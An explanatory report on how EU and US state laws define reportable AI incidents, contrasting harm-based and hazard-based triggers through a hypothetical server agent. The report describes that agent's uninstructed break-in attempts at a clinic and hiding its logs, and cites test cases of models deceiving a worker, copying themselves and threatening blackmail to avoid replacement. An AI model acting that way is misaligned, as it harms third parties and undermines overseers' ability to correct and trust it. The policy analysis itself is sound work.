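# Harm-Based and Hazard-Based Definitions of Reportable AI Incidents

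## What separates a harm, a near miss and a hazard, and why must a reporting law choose?

AI incident reporting means telling an authority or the public that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar reporting, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to do the same. Each law must state a reporting trigger, the set of facts that obliges a company to file a report once it knows them. The main choice in drafting a trigger is whether to require that someone has already been harmed.

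A hypothetical case shows why that choice matters. A company sells an AI agent that maintains customers' servers on its own. Some months after release, the company gives the agent long-term memory, and it begins storing what it learns about passwords and faulty settings. With this information, the agent can break into systems it could not enter before, though it has not yet done so. The new ability is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm whether or not any event has occurred.

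In March a customer asks the agent to recover a missing file. The agent traces a copy to the records server of a nearby clinic and launches an attack, which is a near miss because it fails only because a technician has taken the server offline that night for repairs. In April the agent tries again, gets in and overwrites part of the prescription list. This becomes a harm event when a patient receives the wrong dose as a result and falls ill. Under a harm-based definition the company has nothing to report until April. Under a hazard-based definition, a near miss, a dangerous behaviour or a dangerous condition can be reportable, so an authority could learn about the agent in March or earlier.

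### From hazard to harm event

The terms "harm", "near miss" and "hazard" come from safety engineering. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adapts them to AI as a lifecycle with four stages. It defines a hazard as the conditions or capabilities that enable a system to cause harm. A hazard becomes a "situation" when it enters an environment where it could do damage, such as when a developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities to the public. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. The paper's example is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads. A harm event is one in which the damage happens.

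The hypothetical agent already had customers when it gained its new ability, so the hazard and the situation that exposed people to it began at the same time. The same is true of any hazardous ability that a system gains after release. If the company had found the ability in its laboratory before release, the hazard would have existed for a time without exposing anyone outside the company.

Wei and Heim divide the lifecycle into "issues", which are conditions (hazards and situations), and "incidents", which are events (near misses and harm events). The practical reason for the distinction is that the two are detected differently. An incident can leave traces that somebody may notice, such as a failed attack in a log or a sick patient. An issue that has not yet produced even a near miss goes unnoticed until someone looks for it through audits, model evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts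 to make a system misbehave). The people who find issues may therefore be outside experts who never see an incident, while users and victims see incidents without knowing about the condition behind them.

### Two other ways of drawing the line

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments draw on, divides the same ground differently. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote its definitions after a survey of more than 30 standards, frameworks and legal instruments. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

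- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to such a harm. Both terms have a "serious" grade. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of those outcomes or to an "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Wei and Heim classify near misses as incidents, but Perset and Aranda classify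 them as hazards, so a statute that borrowed only the OECD's definition of "incident" would leave them out.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in November 2020, groups near misses with harms rather than with hazards. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current rules, which define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system plays a part. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light, because reports that didn't qualify as incidents were piling up in the review queue. One report classed as an issue describes how small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet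 exploited.

| Stage of the invented case | Wei and Heim | OECD (Perset and Aranda) | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds the ability in a copy that no customer uses | Hazard (issue) | AI hazard, if harm is plausible | Issue |
| Customers are using an agent that has the ability | Situation (issue) | AI hazard | Issue |
| The attack fails because the clinic's server is offline | Near miss (incident) | AI hazard | Incident |
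| The patient falls ill | Harm event (incident) | AI incident | Incident |

Near misses are the hardest of these to identify. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. An attack on the clinic that the agent's own safety filter stopped would therefore probably not be archived, even if it happened every night. Records often lack the detail needed to classify an event. In an early set of 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database coded, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

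### What a legal definition decides

An archive can tolerate some vagueness in its definitions because an editor can reclassify a record later, but a legal definition has consequences from the day it takes effect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the legal definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and determines the obligations and liabilities of companies along the AI supply chain.

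The choice of trigger first determines who must watch for what. If only harm triggers a report, the maker of the hypothetical agent can comply by tracking complaints, outages and injuries. If a dangerous capability is enough, the company will have something to report only if somebody tests the agent, and tests it again after the memory upgrade. A capability trigger therefore achieves little unless companies are required to test their systems, or at least do so routinely.

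The definition also determines which fact a reporting deadline is counted from, and a company may discover that fact late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. A deadline counted from discovery would not have prevented most of that delay.

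Finally, the definition limits what an authority can learn, because companies tend to read it literally. The best evidence comes from American data-breach law, where some states exempted encrypted data from their notification rules. Kesari (2023), as reported by Wei and Heim, found that companies then did not disclose thefts even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Data breaches are simpler events than AI failures, but there is little reason to expect AI companies to read an exemption less literally.

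### Where definitions differ

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD found existing rules and databases differ on two points: whether near misses qualify and whether actual harm is necessary. Definitions also vary in other ways, so even when two definitions both require harm, one can include an event that the other excludes.

How an event is classified depends on what counts as harm. Suppose the agent had entered the clinic's server, read the patients' files and left. A definition limited to death and injury would not count this as harm, but the intrusion may already be an incident under the OECD's list, which includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. McGregor and colleagues met the same difficulty with at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors held the reports back until someone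 could point to a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified, but they acknowledged that the system's mere existence could also be read as affecting people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

How severe an event must be to count is a separate choice. The AI Incident Database accepts fairly small harms, such as an unjustified account suspension, but excludes ordinary inconvenience. Laws tend to set a higher threshold. The OECD leaves the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

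Definitions also specify a kind of event. The OECD's word "circumstance" can cover a standing condition, whereas the database's editors need a particular occurrence with an identifiable setting. Some definitions start from a cause, such as a malfunction, and can miss cases where a criminal uses an agent that works as designed to rob someone. Older cybersecurity rules have a different gap. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to the US standards institute NIST, both Anthropic and Microsoft wrote that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Part of the federal definition covers only threats to information or computer systems "without lawful authority", and the owner of a misbehaving agent has usually given it permission to use those systems.

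Finally, definitions differ in how they treat tests and internal use. This difference is perhaps the most important one for new capabilities, since a developer's own testers may be the first to see one. Atherton and McGregor presume that errors which remain inside testing are not incidents. The OECD's definition covers development as well as use, so harm that occurs before release can qualify. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, goes further by including events that need not affect any outsider. Its "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whether during development, evaluation or use.

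### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do if it tries or is asked to, and a propensity is what it tends to do without instruction. The invented agent's skill at breaking in is a capability, while its habit of attacking a stranger's server to finish an errand is a propensity. An agent may be very skilled at break-ins and never misuse that skill, or it may attempt them often and fail. The federal definition of a control incident depends on propensity, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal had directed the agent to attack the clinic, the same capability would have done the same damage, but it would not have been a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA define the term. An agent that has the skill but has not used it produces no control incident either. A definition that does not require harm can therefore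 still leave a newly acquired capability unreported. Wei and Heim's account of hazards does cover such a capability, because it explicitly includes capabilities.

### Learning and accountability

Reporting can serve two aims, learning and accountability, which favor different definitions. Reporting for learning is meant to prevent the next failure, and it benefits from near misses because they are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Reporting for accountability is meant to hold someone responsible through penalties or compulsory corrections, and mandatory rules of this type generally apply to severe harm events. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, since people who expect a fine are slow to report their own mistakes. Hoefer describes the same conflict for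 companies, where a candid account of what failed and when the engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help the next safety team. McGregor and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a lower tier of report that does not presume an incident has occurred. A company could then disclose early, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave the classification for later. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the precise goal of incident reporting for AI agents is still undefined, and they list documentation, reproducing the failure and assessing liability among the candidates.

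### A range with two ends

"Harm-based" and "hazard-based" describe the ends of a range of reporting triggers, which runs from a death to a capability that no one has used. Minor harm, near misses and dangerous behaviour fall in between. A single law can fall at several points on this range, because each clause of a definition sets its own condition. The EU's AI Act definition covers only harmful outcomes. In California's SB 53, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, three of the four kinds of reportable event require harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been injured.

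## When does the EU AI Act require a report?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It obliges some companies to report "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
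- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A reportable event therefore needs an incident, a causal link and an outcome. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission published for consultation in September 2025, gives the fullest official interpretation of these terms. Under it, almost anything can be an incident and the causal link can be long, so the list of outcomes largely determines which events must be reported.

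### Incident, malfunction and cause

The Act doesn't define "incident", but the European Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. It says a malfunction occurs when a function does not work as intended or a system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. It gives the same examples of both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Most AI systems routinely produce some of these. The hypothetical agent's failed attack on the clinic in March would also qualify, since its maker never intended it to attack a stranger's server. But an incident must be reported only if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

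The Commission's test for causation is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the incident. A probable causal link is enough, and the link can run through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a physician relies on a system's misreading of a medical image, chooses the wrong treatment and harms the patient. In another, a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. These examples suggest a broad duty to report, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

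The Commission counts only harm that arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit may exclude little of the harm involving a general-purpose coding agent, because its maker can foresee many kinds of misuse, including computer break-ins.

### An outcome that needs no injury

The Commission takes its description of serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. It includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. Medical or surgical treatment that prevents such an illness or impairment also counts, so a patient who is treated in time has still suffered serious harm. This is the closest the draft comes to counting a near miss. In the hypothetical case, the patient who took the wrong dose would meet the threshold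 if it put them in hospital overnight, but perhaps not if they were unwell at home for a day.

A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include a power substation that can't be repaired or replaced for years, and the loss of essential records that can't be reliably restored, such as patient data. A blackout that engineers end after two days would probably fall outside (b), although it would count under (a) if someone died. Damage to property is serious when the owner can no longer use the thing for its purpose. The Commission thinks the repair cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but the cost is not decisive.

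Unlike the other outcomes, outcome (c) can occur without anyone being injured or anything breaking. The Commission's examples are a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. "Harm-based" is still a fair label for the definition, but the harm can be a purely legal wrong.

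If the agent had broken in and only read the clinic's files, outcomes (a), (b) and (d) would not apply. Outcome (c) might, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and a break-in can put someone in breach of data-protection law. But (c) requires an infringement of somebody's obligations, and the agent has none, so an authority would have to show that the clinic, the customer or the agent's maker had failed in a legal duty.

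The Commission also reads (c) narrowly. It argues that the whole duty concerns serious incidents, and that only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale" are reportable. An infringement limited to a single clinic's files may not meet that test. The Act's wording suggests that any infringement is enough, because the word "serious" appears in the other three outcomes but not in this one. The draft guidance isn't fully consistent either, since one of its examples of indirect causation is a single person who is denied a loan because of a faulty credit score. Either that refusal is not reportable, or scale matters less than the Commission suggests. The guidance can't settle the question, because only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

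### Two duties to report

Two provisions use the definition. One is Article 73, which covers providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop such a system or market it under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring or operating critical infrastructure.

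The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for outcome (b). The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. Companies and public bodies that use a system ("deployers") must inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according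 to Latham & Watkins.

Article 73 requires less reporting where other EU laws already require reports. For AI in medical devices, and for many systems in energy, water and finance, the provider has to report only rights infringements under the AI Act, and all other incidents fall under the other law. Some of those laws require reports of a wider range of incidents. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, for example, requires operators of essential services to report, within 24 hours, incidents that significantly disrupt the service or could do so. A water company might therefore have to report an AI failure that nearly cut off supply, even though Article 73 alone would not require it.

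The hypothetical agent probably isn't high-risk, because maintaining ordinary servers is not on the list of sensitive purposes. If it isn't, Article 73 would not require its maker to report even the patient's illness.

Article 55(1)(c) could apply instead if the company also makes the underlying model and that model is among the most powerful. It covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay", the provision's only deadline, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national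 authorities where appropriate. act legal adds that the Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease companies' fear of incriminating themselves.

This second duty contains a mismatch, because Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates *models*, which are components of systems. The September 2025 draft leaves this problem to separate Commission guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

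### What the Code of Practice adds

The code dates from July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers serious incidents, signatories agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports, media coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents to them. A report should describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it, and include a root cause analysis.

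The code also supplies the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. They match those of Article 73, but the code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by a person or the model itself. This addition makes the code more useful than the definition alone for events like the hypothetical case, because a successful break-in at the clinic could be reportable even if the agent only read the files.

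Under Commitment 9, a near miss does not prompt a report by itself. But when a signatory reports a serious incident, it should include any related patterns from its monitoring, and the code gives data on near misses as an example. So if an agent causes a serious incident in April after a failed attempt in March, the authority may learn of the March attempt from the April report. A different commitment, on updating a model's safety report, has broader triggers.

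### What is in force in December 2026

The Article 73 duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems began to apply on 2 August 2026, but no provider appears to owe a report under it yet. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", had postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The amending regulation did not change Articles 3(49) and 73, but until Article 6 applies, no system seems to be high-risk in law. This is an inference from the dates, though it is hard to see another sensible reading.

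| Duty | Who informs whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system informs a national authority, or the AI Office if the same company built the general-purpose model and the system on it (with exceptions) | Formally applicable since August 2026, but without effect until the classification rules start on 2 December 2027 (sensitive purposes) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
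| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk informs the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Applicable since 2 August 2025; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Systems that "present a risk", Articles 20 and 26 | Provider or deployer of a high-risk system informs a national authority | Postponed to the same two dates as the classification rules |

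The main official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is unclear whether adding long-term memory to an agent would count as a significant design change. The answer could determine whether Article 73 ever applies to an older high-risk system that has gained a dangerous ability.

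The Commission appears not to have finalised its guidance. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and closed the consultation on 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice. The draft was still missing some examples. With the high-risk rules postponed to late 2027, the Commission is under less pressure to finish the guidance.

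Article 55(1)(c) is therefore the operative part of the regime. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such questions can uncover facts that no reporting trigger covers, but the AI Office has to know that there is something to ask about. OpenAI had told the office about an intrusion by its models in July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) argue that this intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

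### The words that disappeared

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, was much closer to a hazard-based trigger. It defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed outcome. "Might have led" describes a near miss, and "might lead" describes an incident whose consequences are still to come. If those words had become law and the agent had been a high-risk system, its maker would probably have had to report the failed attack in March, at least if the attack could have caused serious harm to a patient. But the proposal still required an incident, so it would not have covered an ability to break in that the agent had never used.

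The AI Act's wording closely resembles that of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which was very likely the model. That regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat.

The Council, which represents the member governments, seems to have removed the conditional wording in its December 2022 negotiating position. Parliament's June 2023 position kept it, but the final Act follows the Council's. The Act's recitals, where EU legislators explain their choices, repeat the list of outcomes but give no reason for the change. Concern about the number of reports is a plausible explanation, but only a guess.

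The negotiators did widen the definition of "serious incident" in another respect, by adding breaches of obligations to protect fundamental rights. The 2021 proposal dealt with these obligations separately, in its reporting article, where only a malfunction that breached them counted. Under the final text, an incident that isn't a malfunction can qualify too.

The Act left out several provisions found in the medical-device rules. Those rules define "incident" to include malfunctions, user errors that stem from a device's ergonomics, inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side-effects. A manufacturer who is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the rise could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks.

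Oddly, whether a near miss must be reported can therefore depend on the type of product. If diagnostic software that is legally a medical device misses a tumour and a radiologist notices in time, the manufacturer may have to report the error because it might have led to serious harm. But if an AI safety component in a lift fails and a passenger jumps clear of the doors, Article 73 does not require a report.

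### Does "indirectly" make the definition preventive?

The surviving word "indirectly" might seem to make up for some of this, because it covers events far from the injury, such as a wrong score or a bad recommendation. The European Commission also lists an "early warning system" first among the aims of Article 73, so one could conclude that a company should report the remote cause when it appears, without waiting for the harm.

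The wording doesn't support that conclusion. "Indirectly" allows more steps between the incident and the outcome, but the outcome must still occur. In the hypothetical case, the April break-in led to an altered prescription list, then a wrong dose, then an illness. Because the Act covers indirect causes, the human error at the pharmacy doesn't break that chain. In March the server went offline but no patient was harmed, so there was no outcome for the incident to have caused, even indirectly.

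The references to probability in Article 73 concern the cause of a harm, and the harm itself must already have happened. The provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and where someone has died, suspecting a link is enough.

Two passages in the European Commission's draft guidance also tie reporting to harm that has occurred. Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", a term that includes conduct "likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission states that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so likely harm alone is not enough. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, an incident is significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or is *capable* of causing it. The Commission would treat a NIS2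 incident as a serious incident under the AI Act only where the disruption has occurred and is irreversible. Sidhu and colleagues likewise conclude that the Act's definition rests mainly on realised harm and leaves out near misses.

Reports made under this kind of definition can still prevent later harm. If a hiring tool has rejected women for a month, a report can protect later applicants. And because outcome (c) does not require an injury, an authority may learn of a rights infringement before the same fault physically hurts anyone. But this approach works poorly for a capability that could cause very great damage the first time a system uses it, because the report would come only after the damage.

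### The case for waiting for harm

Legal certainty is probably the best argument for the Act's choice. A company that faces a fine of 3% of its turnover needs to know when it must report. A patient's death is a matter of fact, but two honest engineers can disagree about whether an error *might* have killed someone, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

The definition is less clear than this suggests, because "serious", "irreversible" and "indirectly" all need interpretation. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, describes broad industry criticism of terms that the Act leaves undefined or vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raises the question of how to assess uniformly when an incident becomes serious. These difficulties would mostly remain under a wider trigger, which would also require judging what might have happened.

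The other argument, which the European Commission makes, is that focusing on serious incidents spares authorities the burden of information they need not act on. This argument is especially strong for AI because the Commission interprets "incident" so broadly. If every misclassification counts as an incident, and almost any misclassification in a medical or hiring system might have led to harm, the 2021 wording could have required reports of ordinary statistical error. Medical-device makers are subject to similar wording, but their products usually fail less often. A narrower definition of "incident" would also have addressed this problem, while still letting the Act cover serious near misses.

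EU lawmakers have accepted earlier triggers elsewhere. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must report an exploited vulnerability whether or not it leads to damage.

The AI Act also requires reports about high-risk systems that "present a risk", even if no serious incident has occurred. Article 79 takes this phrase from product-safety law, where it means, roughly, that a product could harm health, safety or other protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. Under Article 20, a provider who becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system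 may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it.

This duty is in effect hazard-based. If the hypothetical agent were a high-risk system, the failed attack in March could trigger the duty, and so could a convincing laboratory test known only within the company. But Articles 20 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report incidents, but it does not require them to notify the AI Office whenever a model presents a risk.

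## Which incidents must be reported without an injury under California, New York and Illinois law?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California wrote its definition in 2025, New York copied it in 2026, and Illinois appears to have done the same. Under this definition, the only kind of event that developers must report when nobody has been hurt is a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have covered more events that hurt nobody, including the theft of a model.

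### California's four kinds of incident

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

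- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

A company that only builds products on somebody else's model has no duty to report. The maker of the hypothetical server agent would have to report only if it had trained a frontier model itself, and we will assume that it had.

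Under the clause on weights, a developer must report a theft only once someone has died or been injured as a result. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but a resulting death or injury may occur months later in another country and may never be traced to the stolen copy. The EU's code of practice is stricter and sets a five-day deadline for reporting such thefts.

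The clause on catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold. SB 53 defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
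- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law does not specify whether the actual harm must reach the same figures. The harm probably must, because an injury to one person would hardly show that a risk of 50 deaths had materialised. This is also the only clause under which damage to property counts. If a model attacked a company's network on its own and caused losses of $200 million without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the deception clause applied.

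In the hypothetical case, the patient's illness in April would probably count as bodily injury under SB 53. The maker would have to report it if the agent's unrequested break-in amounted to a "loss of control", which the law does not define. The failed attack in March would not qualify. A successful break-in in which the agent only read the clinic's files would not qualify either, although the EU's definition might cover it as an infringement of rights.

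### The deception clause

A model must use deceptive techniques to meet this clause, so an unused ability to deceive is not enough. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop does not meet the clause either, because it has not deceived its developer. A failed attempt probably does count, since the clause requires the model to use deception to subvert the controls but does not require it to succeed.

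The developer must also be the target of the deception. The clause does not apply if a model lies to a customer, a website or an outside tester, or uses deception to get past a customer's security software. This limit seems deliberate, because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of a "frontier developer or user", while the deception clause mentions only the developer. The purpose of the deception also matters. A model that invents test results to make its work look finished has misled its developer, but it has not necessarily tried to subvert the developer's monitoring.

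The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a company tests whether its model will lie to its supervisors and the model does, the company does not have to report it. But if the company is testing the model's hacking skills and finds that it has falsified its own logs, the exception should not apply, because the test had another purpose. Legislators presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for testing for deception, but the exception excludes the tests in which a developer is most likely to see it first.

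The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, inadvertently illustrates how much these conditions exclude. To explain why loss of control is a concern, it describes four cases:

- OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a vision-impaired human so that a worker would help it past a puzzle designed to block bots.
- A model that was due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor.
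- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponents.
- Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.

All four occurred in tests or experiments, and only the self-copying looks like deception of a developer. Probably none of them would have been reportable under the clause the same analysis sets out.

The hardest condition to apply is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to connect the deception to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The law does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the previous model, the developer's own risk assessment at release or the world without the model. "Demonstrates" also seems to require evidence, not just suspicion.

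Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a coding agent materially increases catastrophic risk when it secretly switches off its own activity log. One might argue that the law lists evading the developer's control as one of three ways a catastrophe could arise, and that an agent hiding its actions has begun to evade control. The other might reply that a missing log is no evidence that 50 people could die. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, Cal OES may never learn that the question came up.

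The agent's failed attack in March would not meet the clause, because its target was a clinic. If the agent had also altered its logs to hide the attack from its maker, the maker would have to consider filing a report. The clinic attack might then help show increased risk, because an agent that attacks strangers' servers and hides it could do the same to a hospital network or a utility. Cal OES faced a real case in 2026, when it had to decide how the definition applied to an intrusion by OpenAI's models.

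### What "imminent risk" changes

SB 53 also gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, once it learns that a critical safety incident carries an "imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring someone. Because the event must already be a critical safety incident, imminent risk affects only how quickly the developer reports and to whom. For example, this rule does not require a company to report a fault it finds that could let its agent shut down a hospital tomorrow.

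The committee's September analysis gives the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon, an emergency that calls for immediate notice. But if nobody has released the weapon, no harm has yet resulted from a catastrophic risk, and none of the other clauses obviously applies. Read literally, the law does not require a report in the committee's own example. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, but a reporting duty exists partly for companies that would not.

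SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose certain dangers to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, even when nobody has been hurt. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore lawfully reveal a dangerous capability that the company has no duty to report as an incident. The law does not require such disclosures, and it does not protect outside testers because legislators removed contractors from its coverage.

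The employment provisions define a critical safety incident slightly differently, so that a theft of model weights counts if it damages property. This definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not extend the company's duty to report.

### How the injury requirement entered the law

A year before SB 53, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a trigger that required no harm at all. Wiener's SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The increase could come about in four ways:

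- a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorised access to its weights, or the weights "escaped";
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone made unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of having facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, not to its definition of an incident.

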